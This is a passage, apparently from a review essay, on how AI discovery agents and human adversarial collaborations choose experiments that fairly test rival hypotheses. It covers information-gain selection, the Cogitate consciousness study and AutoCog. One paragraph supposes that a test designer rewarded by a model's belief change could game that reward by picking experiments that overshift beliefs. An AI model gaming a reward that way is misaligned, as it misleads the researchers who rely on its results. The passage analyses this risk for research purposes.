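It isn't clear how much the choice of sequences contributed. Performance on simulated data became notably worse when the researchers removed the loop in which the critic and theorist improve the theories, but that tests a different part of the system. The ranking also gave every theory the same probability at the start of each round, so a theory that earlier answers had almost ruled out counted as much as the leading one. As a result, the system could use participants' time to separate theories that were no longer serious rivals.

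### Asking a model to choose, or calculating the gain

A developer could skip the calculation and ask a language model which experiment would be most informative. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on biological data. Each case had a hypothesis, such as a claim that a drug lowers the activity of a gene in a certain kind of cancer cell, and 16 related experiments with their published results hidden. Each approach selected one result at a time to reveal.

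To calculate the gain, one model generated two hypothetical results for each experiment, one that supported the claim the experiment directly tested and one that didn't. Another model, Ibis0, estimated the probability of the main hypothesis given each result. Igoe and colleagues had trained Ibis0 with proper scoring rules to give accurate probabilities. The system then chose the experiment with the greatest expected fall in entropy.

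| How the selector chose the first experiment | Average information gained (bits) |
|---|---|
| Calculated gain | 0.155 |
| Asking a language model, best result | 0.062 |
| Random choice | 0.023 |

Asking Ibis0 directly worked no better than asking the other models, so training it to give accurate probabilities helped only when the system also did the calculation.

The advantage is probably smaller than these numbers suggest. Igoe and colleagues measured information gain as the change in an Ibis0 model's beliefs, which favours a method that uses Ibis0 to choose experiments. On the drug experiments, the best calculated choices and the best prompted choices were about equally good. When the measure was how quickly belief moved towards the right answer, calculating the choice took 30–40% fewer experiments than choosing at random, but did only slightly better than asking Claude Opus 5 to choose.

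The list of possible experiments also limits the selector, which had only 16 to choose from in this comparison. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) has a language model write the list before a program scores each entry, because nobody can calculate the gain for infinitely many experiments. A program can only pick the best test on its list, so a proposer that writes the list can still leave out an experiment that might refute its hypothesis.

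Using a model's change of belief as the designer's reward is also risky. Every model that Igoe and colleagues tested overreacted to evidence. Measured in log-odds, the original version of Qwen3, answering without extended reasoning, changed its beliefs about eight times as much as it should have. The Ibis0 model that measured the information gained changed its beliefs more than twice as much as it should have. A designer rewarded in this way could learn to choose experiments that shift the model's beliefs more than the evidence justifies. To prevent this, a developer would need to check, on cases where the answer is known, whether the experiments that changed the model's beliefs also made them more accurate.

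## Adversarial collaboration among human scientists

A test designer can also get rival hypotheses from people who believe them. In an *adversarial collaboration*, scientists who hold opposing hypotheses design a study together and agree beforehand on what would count against each. In his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman argues that theorists' bias enters when they design experiments, because intuition leads them to the ones likely to support their view. A rival pushes for experiments that could contradict that view.

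### A dispute about goals

Gary Latham and Miriam Erez disagreed about whether people are more committed to a goal if they helped to set it. In their experiments, Latham found that taking part made little difference, while Erez found that it mattered. With Edwin Locke as mediator, they read each other's studies and listed the differences that might explain the conflict. According to *It was science at its best*, an account from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, these included how important the tasks seemed, whether people discussed the goals in groups, and where the researchers worked (Erez in Israel, Latham in North America). Some of these explanations came up only because the two met in person, since their published papers had left out details of the procedure.

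Latham and Erez each designed two experiments, which research assistants ran. Latham, Erez and Locke reported in 1988 that the main cause of the conflicting results was the wording of the instructions. When Latham's team assigned a goal, a friendly experimenter told people that it was difficult but attainable. Erez's team just told people what score to reach. Participation in setting goals looked better in Erez's experiments largely because Erez compared it with a curt order. Four other differences in procedure also contributed, including how hard the goals were.

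This is the same kind of fault as in the trivial VAV1 test, where the choice of comparison group determines the result. Nothing suggests that either scientist chose the wording to get a particular answer. Each laboratory followed its own routine, and only a rival noticed that the routine mattered.

### Linda the bank teller

Kahneman named the method and tried it on one of his own best-known findings. People read about Linda, who is outspoken, studied philosophy and cares about discrimination. Most then judge that Linda is more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and Amos Tversky attributed the error to people judging how closely Linda resembles a typical member of each group.

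Ralph Hertwig thought that the wording partly caused the error. In "bank tellers and active feminists", the word "and" might mean everyone in either group, as in "we invited friends and colleagues". Hertwig predicted that the error would disappear if people estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fitted a clearer description, such as "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement". Kahneman predicted that the error would persist with that wording, but agreed that asking about bank tellers who are feminists would remove it.

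Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, describe the three experiments that followed, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Separate groups of students estimated each number, so nobody could notice a contradiction. In the first experiment, each student also estimated the number of high school teachers. Hertwig proposed dropping this extra question for the second experiment. For the third, Kahneman proposed five extra categories, which students had to rank together with the main one before estimating. The average estimates were:

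| Description | First experiment | Second experiment (Hertwig's proposal) | Third experiment (Kahneman's proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Bank tellers "who are" feminists | 34.6 | 23.1 | not used |

In the first experiment, the error appeared with all three wordings, including the one both men had expected to remove it. In later experiments, each man's proposal produced the result he had predicted. Hertwig's clearer wordings removed the error when there was no extra question, and "and are" produced it again when there were five extra categories. If each man had run only his own experiment, they could have published confident papers that contradicted each other.

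Hertwig and Kahneman still disagreed at the end, but Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman accepted that some conditions override judgment by resemblance. In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) later reported a preregistered replication with 1,032 people. They found the error again for Linda and no support for the ambiguity explanation. But they found no error for James, a second character from the original study, so the results didn't fully support the resemblance account either.

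### The protocol

Mellers and colleagues ended with a set of rules, some of which they wished they had followed themselves. Together with the practice of the 1988 study, they give roughly this procedure:

1. *State the dispute.* Each side studies the other's work, and they agree on what they disagree about. McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Theoretical adversarial collaboration*, add a useful step from their own work on theories of consciousness and physics. Before criticising Müller's theory, McQueen wrote the strongest version of it under Müller's supervision.
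2. *Appoint an arbiter.* Both sides choose a colleague they trust to coordinate the work, settle disputes and collect the data.
3. *Design the first study together.* Both sides have to agree on the details, so each has a veto.
4. *Fix the predictions.* Each side names results that would change its mind at least to some extent, and says how it would interpret results it doesn't expect. The arbiter writes this down.
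5. *Allow a second try.* The rules assume that the first study will be inconclusive. Each side may then propose one more experiment, and the arbiter resolves any disagreement about it, so the veto no longer holds.
6. *Publish together.* The arbiter reports the results and the agreed conclusions, and each side may add a discussion of limited length. If one side refuses to cooperate, the arbiter can publish with the other.

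The double veto guards against both of the worthless tests described earlier, because a rival would reject the trivial VAV1 test and the proposer would reject the impossible one. However, a veto can only remove bad tests, and two cautious parties could keep vetoing until the only test left could not count against either one's position.

### Two theories of consciousness

The largest published example is the Cogitate Consortium's test of two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) holds that consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself as a unified whole, and its proponents think this network is mostly at the back of the brain. Global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), from Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues, holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and that the prefrontal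 cortex, at the front, plays a central part. Its proponents call the sudden burst of activity that starts a broadcast "ignition".

Starting in 2018, proponents of global neuronal workspace theory and integrated information theory worked with neutral researchers to plan the experiment and set the pass and fail criteria. The proponents also put their names to the published protocol. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the results in *Nature*. The neutral teams collected and analysed all the data, so the theorists could not pick favourable results during the analysis.

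The 256 participants looked at images of faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes. Each image faced left, right or forwards and stayed on screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Participants had to spot a few target images, and in each block of trials half of the images came from categories irrelevant to the task. The teams scanned 120 people with fMRI, which tracks blood flow, and 102 with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. For fMRI and MEG, the teams tuned their analyses on a third of the data and ran the final versions on the rest.

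| Question | IIT's prediction | GNWT's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can a program read off what the person sees? | Best at the back, and adding prefrontal data won't help | In the prefrontal cortex as well | Faces and objects could be told apart in both places. The direction a face was pointing was clear at the back but almost absent at the front. Adding prefrontal data didn't help. |
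| How does the activity last while the image stays on screen? | It continues at the back for as long as the image does | A burst at the front when the image appears and another when it vanishes | At the back, 25 of 657 electrodes tracked the duration. At the front, none of 655 showed both bursts. |
| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the image lasts | The front and the areas specialised for faces or objects, briefly | The planned measure supported neither. A second, exploratory measure found the brief link to the front and no lasting link at the back. |

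Some of these failures are stronger evidence than others, because a failed prediction counts against a hypothesis only if the test had good power. The test that failed to find GNWT's predicted second burst probably had good power, since the same analysis found the double pattern in visual areas, and many prefrontal electrodes responded strongly when the image appeared. The test of IIT's synchrony prediction was weaker, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

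### The argument about the theories' cores

The results did little to change the public debate. The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, who reviewed the paper and has a theory of his own, judged that the consortium had not specified carefully enough where in the brain it would test each prediction (Zimmer, 2025, *The New York Times*). Lau then helped write an open letter, signed by 124 experts, that called IIT pseudoscience and objected that the experiment hadn't tested the theory's fundamental claims. Tononi and colleagues replied that the letter had "much fervor and little fact".

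Ferrante and colleagues largely concede the point about fundamental claims. Each theory has a mathematical or computational core and a proposal about where in the brain it operates. The experiment tested the proposed locations because the cores are hard to measure directly. A theorist could therefore respond to a bad result by proposing a different location and keeping the core unchanged.

That seems to be a limit on what the study could refute, but not a reason to dismiss the study. Proponents had argued for these claims about the brain and agreed in advance that they were fair to test. If the claims can fail without counting against the theory, earlier successes of the same kind shouldn't have counted in its favour either. *No Support Beyond Reach* (2026) addresses this problem with an index of how central a measure is to a theory.

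### How each side shapes the test

A theorist who can't choose the test alone can still make it easier for the theory to pass, for example by making a *vague prediction*, which more results can satisfy. For the question about duration, Cogitate required the predicted pattern for at least one of three features: the image's category, identity or direction. If a false prediction has a 5% chance of passing on each of three independent features, it has a 14% chance of passing on at least one.

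Another way is to make a *safe prediction*, one that will probably come true even if the theory is false. The psychologist Joel Snyder told Zimmer that other theories could have generated the same predictions as the two theories in the study. Several theories do share IIT's first prediction. The consortium had marked that prediction as non-critical for IIT, so a failure would have counted less against the theory. But IIT's proponents listed it first among their successes in their own discussion of the results.

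Trying to include every theory may also lead to safe predictions. Another consortium, Intrepid, compares several theories of consciousness. Its paper *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* explains that an experiment usually tests one theory more directly than the others. Supporters of the other theories need extra assumptions to predict anything, so they have little confidence in their predictions. Looking for a test on which every theory predicts something can also lead to a compromise that is peripheral to all of them.

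The third way works after the results are in, and exploits a difficulty that the French physicist Pierre Duhem described in the early twentieth century. A hypothesis doesn't predict a result by itself. It does so only together with *auxiliary assumptions*, for instance that the instruments work and that the sample is suitable:

hypothesis and auxiliary assumptions → predicted result

no predicted result → the hypothesis is false, or at least one auxiliary assumption is

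The *Duhem problem* is that when a prediction fails, logic alone doesn't settle whether to give up the hypothesis or one of the assumptions behind the test. In the VAV1 experiment, a scientist who sees no rise in IL-2 can conclude that the gene doesn't matter or that the CRISPR tool failed to switch it on.

Scientists can use probability to divide the blame between the hypothesis and the auxiliary assumption, but the split depends on how much they trusted the assumption beforehand. Suppose the VAV1 hypothesis starts at 50% and, for simplicity, IL-2 rises if and only if the hypothesis is true and the tool works. If IL-2 doesn't rise, a scientist who was 90% sure of the tool should give the hypothesis a 9% chance, while one who was only 60% sure should give it 29%. A proponent who claims 90% confidence in the tool before the experiment and 60% afterwards therefore roughly triples the hypothesis's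 chance without disputing any of the data.

IIT's proponents did something of this kind when the synchrony prediction failed. They blamed the small number of electrodes, suggested that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies than predicted, and complained that the analysis had departed from the registered plan for selecting electrodes. They could be right about all three. The neutral team acknowledged that the electrodes were sparse, and a hypothesis shouldn't be rejected because an instrument failed. But everyone knew in advance that epilepsy surgeons, not theorists, would decide where the electrodes went.

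The philosopher Imre Lakatos distinguished good rescues of a theory from bad ones by whether they lead to new predictions. Kahneman's rescue after the Linda experiments met this test, because he suggested that people who judged a single description had reasoned more carefully than usual and predicted that the error would return if they were mildly distracted. IIT's rescue is also testable, with denser recordings. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) plan further tests of both theories in other primates and in mice.

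It is better to test the auxiliary assumptions at the same time as the hypothesis. A laboratory can measure directly whether the CRISPR tool raised VAV1 activity, which would serve the same purpose as the diamond laboratory's control measurements. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* explains that Intrepid's scientists also register their predictions beforehand for a Bayesian comparison of the theories. If each side also had to register its confidence in the equipment, neither could lower that confidence later without anyone noticing.

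### Whether anyone changes their mind

Kahneman describes a disagreement with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman. He would design an experiment and get her to agree that a certain result would contradict her theory. When he got that result, she would find a plausible reason within minutes why it fitted her theory after all. He did the same when she designed tests of his theory. He compares the effect of having to explain an unwelcome result to gaining 15 IQ points.

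His explanation is that reasoning backwards is easier than reasoning forwards. Before the experiment, it is easier for a theorist to concede that an unwelcome result would be a problem than to find an unobvious extra assumption that leads from the theory to that result. Once the result is known, the theorist can work back from it. On this account, people are honest both when they make their promises and when they break them. Kahneman predicted that the consciousness theorists would break theirs. Dehaene (2026), in lecture slides from the year after the *Nature* paper, still argues that the prefrontal cortex carries a code for whatever a person consciously perceives, citing recordings from experiments in which subjects didn't have to report what they saw.

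*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) surveyed people who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, and 29 of the 87 contacted replied. About 34% said somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated. Nobody said the results favoured the other side, and five complained that their opponent had changed too little. Most still thought the work was better than their other research, and 27 of the 29 would do it again.

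These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a project, and Isch and colleagues relied on self-reports. Still, good evidence can leave few participants with changed minds. Many of the projects found that each side was right under some conditions, in which case neither should have abandoned its position. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Zimmer that the most to hope for is that *other* people change their minds. Likewise, in a discovery agent, the judge needs good evidence, and persuading the proposer hardly matters.

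### The case for the method and its critics

Cory Clark, Philip Tetlock and colleagues are the method's main advocates. In *Keep your enemies close* (2022) they argue that open-science rules such as preregistration can't stop researchers from choosing definitions and measures that protect a favoured theory. A rival could reject a measure of "prejudice" or "commitment" that suits the author. The best support for this argument comes from the arbiters surveyed by Isch and colleagues. They could see the choices each team would have made alone, and reported that those choices would have led to confident and contradictory results.

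Critics mostly doubt that the method can be used widely. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* objects that such projects are slow and expensive, compare only a few theories at a time, and may not eliminate any, because theorists revise their theories in response. Cogitate took seven years from planning to publication. According to Kahneman, the Templeton Foundation was spending $20 million on five collaborations about consciousness, an average of $4 million each. One survey counted 29 theories of consciousness, which make 406 pairs, so testing every pair at that price would cost about $1.6 billion.

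Tetlock himself raised a more basic problem in 2009, when he and Gregory Mitchell wrote that adversarial collaboration is most feasible where it is least needed, between respectful rivals with testable theories and shared standards of evidence. Most of the successes so far have involved rivals like these. Camps that disagree about what counts as evidence are unlikely to agree on a test. Isch and colleagues now recommend the method for selected disputes, not for science in general.

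### What carries over to AI

One reason human rivals are useful to each other, in a way that two prompts to one model are not, is that they have reputations to protect. Hertwig and Kahneman both wanted to win, so each had a reason to look for an experiment that would count against the other's hypothesis. A model merely prompted to defend a hypothesis loses nothing when the hypothesis fails. It may also have less reason to explain the failure away, but any reward that gave it a human rival's motive to attack would probably also give it a motive to explain away its own failures.

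Separate knowledge is harder to replace. Erez and Latham could find the fault in the instructions because they had spent years doing the same work in different ways. Suppose two reviewers each overlook a certain kind of flaw 30% of the time. If their oversights are independent, both miss it 9% of the time. If the reviewers are copies that overlook the same flaws, adding the second veto leaves the rate at 30%.

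Scientists also care about their reputations after the study ends. They will meet the arbiter again, and their students and colleagues will read the paper. This lets the arbiter pressure an uncooperative party by threatening to publish without them. A model assigned a role for a single run has no reputation to protect afterward, so the developer has to build consequences into the system, for example by withholding the verdict until both roles have committed to their predictions.

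In other respects, models could do better than people. McQueen and Müller exchanged the roles of advocate and critic, but over two projects about different theories. A developer could have models repeat the same dispute with the roles reversed. If the winning hypothesis changes when the models switch sides, the verdict depended on which model argued each side, not on the evidence.

A developer can also rerun an AI proposer, which suggests a remedy for Kahneman's 15 points. Before the real experiment, the developer could present a made-up unwelcome result to a copy of the proposer as genuine and record how it explains the result away. The test designer could then add a control for each plausible explanation. This would work poorly with people because they remember the rehearsal, but a fresh copy of the model would have no memory of it. None of the human protocols includes anything like this,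 and it would need testing, since a model might detect that the result was invented.

Finally, the models on each side could commit to a prediction by writing it as a program that takes in the data and returns a pass or a fail. They would also state their confidence in each auxiliary assumption. This would keep either side from reinterpreting a vague prediction afterwards. A program can still encode a safe prediction, though, and a fail doesn't show whether the hypothesis or the equipment was at fault. Some systems deliberately let agents revisit that question. In *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences* (2026), the language-model agents that defend each theory may revise their auxiliary claims after every round. This is reasonable as long as the revised theory is tested in a new experiment and gets no credit for explaining the old one.

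## Language models as adversarial collaborators

AutoCog is the fullest working example of an adversarial collaboration between language models. Two agents each defend a theory of how people make decisions, and each designs an experiment whose results should support its own theory over the other. AutoCog then recruits people online and runs the experiments on them.

### The task and the rival theories

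Participants see two imaginary products, A and B, and choose the one they think is better. Several experts have rated both products, and the screen shows how accurate each expert is. In the simplest version every rating is 0 or 1. Psychologists have three standard theories of how people choose:

- *Take-the-best.* Follow the most accurate expert who rates the two products differently, and ignore the rest.
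- *Tallying.* Count the experts who favour each product, and ignore their accuracy.
- *Weighted adding.* Multiply each rating by the expert's accuracy, add up the results, and choose the product with the higher total.

Suppose an expert who is right 90% of the time prefers A, while two who are right 80% and 70% of the time prefer B. Take-the-best chooses A and tallying chooses B. Weighted adding also chooses B, since 0.8 + 0.7 is more than 0.9.

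In AutoCog, a theory is an English description plus a short Python program that gives the probability of each choice. The program also specifies a range for anything that varies between people, such as how often they answer at random.

### One cycle

1. Each agent proposes an experiment, meaning a set of experts, their accuracies and the pairs of products to show. It also proposes a *metric*, a formula that turns the answers into one number. The prompt asks for a design whose outcome the agent's own theory predicts and the rival theory doesn't.
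2. AutoCog simulates both theories on each design and checks that the metric separates them.
3. It runs one experiment from each agent, with 25 new people in each.
4. It simulates both theories on every experiment so far, including those the rival proposed, and compares the results with what people did. An arbiter agent, which defends neither theory, then picks the theory to change. It can ask for a new program or for a new theory.
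5. Another agent writes up to ten candidate replacements, and AutoCog keeps the one that best fits all the results so far.

In AutoCog, each agent designs tests for the theory it defends, so the proposer and the test designer aren't separate. The safeguard is that the rival agent also designs a test, and both theories are scored on both tests.

Jagadish and colleagues illustrate a cycle with simulated participants who used weighted adding. The two agents defended take-the-best and tallying. The experiment used pairs of products for which these theories predict different choices, and measured how often the participants' choices matched take-the-best. The result fell between the two predictions, nearer to tallying. The arbiter inferred that people use both the number of experts and their accuracy, and the next agent proposed weighted adding. A test designed to separate two wrong theories thus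 led to the correct one, though weighted adding is a standard theory that the model had already learned in training.

### The simulation check

The check in step 2 is a Welch test, which compares two averages while allowing for different amounts of variation:

t = (m₁ − m₂) ÷ √(s₁²/25 + s₂²/25)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the values of the metric under the two theories, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations across simulated participants. AutoCog accepts a design if the two-sided p-value is below 0.01, which requires a t of about 2.7 when s₁ and s₂ are equal.

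For example, suppose the metric is 0.8 under one theory and 0.6 under the other. If the standard deviation is 0.2 under both, t is 3.5 and the design passes. If the standard deviation is 0.3, t is 2.4 and the design fails, because 25 people would be too few to tell the theories apart reliably.

A check like this would reject both the trivial VAV1 test and the impossible one, because the rival hypotheses predict the same result in each. If one of the two theories is exactly right, even a design that barely passes is a good test. With equal variation, the result from 25 people would then be closer to the wrong theory's prediction only about 3% of the time.

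An agent can try up to three experiments, with up to four metrics for each, to pass the check. If none passes, AutoCog runs the last one anyway. The logs should show how often this happened. Such failures are most likely when the two theories have become very similar, which is also when a discriminating test matters most. AutoCog could instead skip the experiment and save the participants for a later cycle.

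The diamond laboratory ran a more demanding simulation before its decisive measurement. Mansouri and colleagues report that one agent simulated the planned decision rule 20,000 times for each of several cases, including a microwave pulse set to the wrong phase. AutoCog simulates only its two theories. It could take a comparable precaution by simulating participants who misread the instructions and checking which theory their responses would seem to support.

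### Recovering known strategies

Jagadish and colleagues first tested AutoCog on simulated participants whose strategy they knew and had left out of the starting theories. They measured a theory's error as the squared difference between the predicted and true shares of participants choosing product B, averaged over 24 pairs of products from an older study. A perfect theory scores 0, and one that predicts an even split for every pair scores at most 0.25.

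With the three standard strategies, the average error was 0.066 for the starting theories and 0.013 for AutoCog's final theories. The better of the two final theories averaged 0.0025, but picking it required knowing the answer. Noise did less damage than one might expect. The average error was 0.011 when coin tosses replaced half of the answers and 0.029 when they replaced three quarters.

AutoCog was less successful at finding the right mechanism. Another language model compared each final theory's decision rule with the true one, scoring 1 for the same rule and 0.5 for a recognisable variant. The average score was 0.70 without noise and 0.53 at the highest noise level.

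Recovering textbook strategies is weak evidence of discovery, because the language model was trained on the textbooks. Jagadish and colleagues therefore also tested AutoCog on six strange strategies. It recovered four of them within five cycles, including *perseveration* (repeating one's previous answer whatever the products are) and *take-the-worst* (consulting the least accurate expert first). The other two, relying on the least accurate expert alone and going against the majority of the three standard theories, needed up to 20 cycles and had large reported errors of 0.14 and 0.21. The four successes are the best evidence that the data can override the language model's priors.

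### Two runs with human participants

The first human run started from take-the-best and weighted adding. Over five cycles AutoCog ran ten experiments on 250 people, who received $0.80 each, or $200 in total. The winning theory gives each expert a weight of

weight = accuracy^γ

where γ differs from person to person. If γ is 0, all experts count equally, which is tallying. If it is 1, the rule is weighted adding, and if it is very large, the most accurate expert dominates, as in take-the-best. One number therefore links all three standard theories.

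The best theory's error on the ten experiments fell from 0.093 after the first cycle to 0.0097 after the fifth. This overstates the improvement, since AutoCog had revised its theories to fit those same experiments. The gain was real but modest on the older study, which AutoCog had not used. There the winning theory's error was 0.038, against 0.054 for weighted adding and nearly 0.08 for the other two. Two earlier projects had reached a similar model by other methods, so the theory was probably not a quirk of AutoCog's procedure.

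In the second run, experts could give ratings above 1, and the starting theories were take-the-best and tallying. AutoCog finished with two theories whose errors were both 0.018, compared with 0.138 for the starting pair:

- *Diminishing returns.* Each extra rating point counts for less than the one before.
- *Satisficing.* People ask only whether each rating reaches some threshold, and then weight the experts by accuracy.

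Jagadish and colleagues plotted the predictions of the last two rivals, satisficing and diminishing returns, and chose diminishing returns. Satisficing had predicted close to a 50–50 choice for 54% of the pairs, compared with 20% for diminishing returns. That is a sensible reason, but the decision came from people looking at a graph rather than from an experiment designed to separate the two.

### The preregistered follow-up

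The researchers then preregistered three predictions of the diminishing-returns theory, along with the analysis code, and tested them on 150 new people.

| Prediction | People | Result | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the theories disagree, choices match diminishing returns more often than a standard theory | 50 | 63% against weighted adding, 68% against tallying, 63% against take-the-best | All below 0.001 |
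| A one-point advantage counts for more at the low end of the scale than at the high end | 100 | 58% chose the product with the low-end advantage | 0.00003 |
| The same difference in ratings matters more when all the ratings are low | 100 | 77.4% chose the expected product when ratings were low, 74.5% when they were high | 0.036 |

The third result is weak. The difference is 2.9 percentage points, with a two-sided 95% confidence interval of −0.3 to 6.1. A one-sided test is legitimate because the researchers registered the direction in advance, but a two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.07.

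A bigger problem is that the follow-up compared diminishing returns with the three standard theories but left out satisficing, which had tied with it. In one trial of the second kind, product A has ratings of 1, 4, 2 and 2, and product B has 0, 5, 2 and 2. Diminishing returns favours A, because going from 0 to 1 is worth more than going from 4 to 5. But a satisficer who checks only whether each rating is at least 1 would also choose A, because B falls short with one expert. A low threshold also predicts the third result, because when every rating is high, both products pass with every expert.

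AutoCog's version of satisficing spreads people's thresholds evenly between 0 and 10, so it predicts roughly no effect in either test. The results count against that version, but narrowing the range is the sort of change AutoCog makes when it revises a theory. The follow-up is therefore good evidence that people don't treat all rating points equally, but much weaker evidence for diminishing returns over a revised satisficing theory. A human scientist who believed in satisficing would probably have insisted on a direct comparison of the two.

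### Whether the designer needs to take sides

Jagadish and colleagues also changed one part of AutoCog at a time and tried to recover three strategies from simulated participants, with three runs for each. In one version, a neutral agent whose prompt included "you have no stake in either theory" designed the experiments. Another replaced the agents' metrics with a fixed formula for the distance between two sets of choices, and another generated the experiments at random.

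| Version | Take-the-best | Take-the-worst | Perseveration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AutoCog | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Neutral designer | same as standard | same as standard | 0 of 3 |
| Fixed metric | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Random experiments | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Random experiments and fixed metric | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The neutral designer's first experiments separated the two starting theories about as well as the advocates' did. The measure of separation averaged 0.091, 0.120 and 0.097 on the three strategies for the neutral designer, and 0.095, 0.067 and 0.076 for the advocates. Both designed experiments that did far better than random ones.

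The result for perseveration suggests that taking sides made a difference, but three runs of each version are weak evidence. If taking sides made no difference and three of the six runs were going to succeed anyway, all three successes would fall on the adversarial side 1 time in 20, and comparing three strategies gave such a split three chances to appear. Three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%, and none out of three with a rate as high as 71%. Simulated participants cost nothing to recruit, so this would be easy to settle with more runs. About 23 of each version would usually be enough to detect a difference between success rates of 80% and 40%.

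Even the three successes are a little doubtful, because only two of the adversarial runs produced a theory whose program uses previous answers. The third success may have come from something like "each person has a favourite side", which predicts nearly the same choices as a theory that people repeat their last answer.

The effect could still be real. The separation score measures how far apart the two current theories are, and neither starting theory involves previous answers, so an experiment could separate them perfectly without revealing perseveration. Advocates looking for any difference that helps their side may try a wider range of metrics and notice the pattern sooner, though nobody has tested this explanation.

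Another weakness of the comparison with random experiments is that this version also dropped the simulation check, so the failures might be due to losing the check rather than the agents' designs. According to Jagadish and colleagues, the fixed metric failed because a formula chosen in advance limits which differences in behaviour can count as evidence, while an agent can write a new metric for each pair of theories.

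No version had an agent test its own theory without a rival, which is the comparison that matters most for a discovery agent. The neutral designer and the advocates both worked with two theories and a check that the experiment could distinguish between them. I would read the table differently if a lone proposer had been tested and had done as well.

The controls therefore provide evidence about whether a designer should take sides, but they don't establish how much damage a proposer does by choosing its own tests.

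They also can't show what real opponents would do, because one model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, plays both advocates, the arbiter and the agents that revise theories.

### Three theories of categories

An earlier paper from the same group, *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences*, divides the work differently. Agents defending rival theories propose experiments, and the system chooses which one to run by calculating expected information gain, so an agent can propose a test that favours its own theory but can't make the system run it.

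The theories concern how people sort things into categories. In one, people compare a new item with examples they remember. In another, they group similar items into clusters. In the third, RULEX, they learn a simple rule and memorise the exceptions. The researchers again simulated the participants, and replaced up to 40% of their answers with random ones.

Without noise, the system always identified the right theory. It also identified the remembered-examples theory at every noise level, and the cluster theory at all but the highest. But when more than 10% of the answers were random, it failed to recover RULEX, and a wrong theory scored higher. The paper suggests that the program-writing tool, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, may be biased towards the other two theories. If so, choosing experiments fairly can't make up for an advocate representing its theory with a poor program,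 whereas human advocates usually bring a model they have spent years refining.

### Similar systems without advocates

Other systems find good theories of behaviour without assigning any agent a theory to defend. *ATLAS* (2026) fits several neural networks to the behaviour of a simulated learner, then chooses experiments on which the networks disagree. It found good models of two learning algorithms with about a tenth as many experiments as choosing at random required, and it did better than experiments designed by experts.

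The coin-flip system *auto-psych* has no advocates either, and its three runs with human participants ended in different explanations. According to the winning theories in two runs, people compare a sequence with a mental picture of randomness. According to the winner in the third, people weigh how likely a fair coin is to have produced the sequence. The theories made similar predictions, and Prystawski and colleagues leave separating them to future experiments. A developer could start an adversarial collaboration from here, with the winner of each run as a rival. These theories would at least come from separate searches and participants, although the same model wrote them all.

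AutoCog and *auto-psych* each work on a single kind of task, as Murphy points out, and both can test a new idea in minutes. Laboratory experiments are slower, and one materials laboratory has tried a simpler method that needs no rival. Takahara, Nishio and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents*, had a single agent, running on GPT-5.5, argue both sides as it looked for the best temperature for growing thin films of a battery material. The agent alternated between "verify" experiments, at temperatures where it expected good crystals, and "falsify" experiments, at temperatures where it expected failure. These correspond to Klayman and Ha's positive and negative tests.

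The agent first predicted that 600 °C would work well, but it didn't. The agent concluded that the best temperature must be lower, then ran a falsify experiment at 700 °C, which produced a good film and overturned that conclusion. In the tenth experiment, it expected 650 °C to fail and got the best film so far. Within a few more attempts, it found the best temperature of the series, 670 °C. Three of the 18 predictions were wrong, two of them in falsify experiments.

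Both surprises were useful, but the agent ran several of the other falsify experiments between 250 and 500 °C, where it had good reason to expect failure. Takahara and colleagues report only one series, with no comparison against an agent that ran only verify experiments. The problem was also easy enough for a much simpler method. Eighteen evenly spaced temperatures between 250 and 750 °C would be about 29 °C apart, so at least one would have fallen in the 650–690 °C range where the best films grew.

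## Test designers rewarded when the other side fails

AutoCog's advocates attack each other's theories because they are prompted to, and neither is rewarded for winning. A developer could instead reward one agent whenever another fails. Researchers have mostly studied this arrangement outside science, in *asymmetric self-play*, where one agent sets tasks and another attempts them. Some discovery agents include critics, but these receive no reward and can only argue.

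### Critics that only argue

Google's Co-Scientist takes a research goal from a scientist and returns a ranked list of hypotheses. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents, all running on Google's Gemini 2.0 models. One agent writes hypotheses, and a "Reflection" agent reviews them. The reviewer first discards obviously bad hypotheses without looking anything up, then searches the literature. It also splits a hypothesis into its assumptions and checks each separately, and it goes through the proposed experiment step by step, looking for ways it could go wrong.

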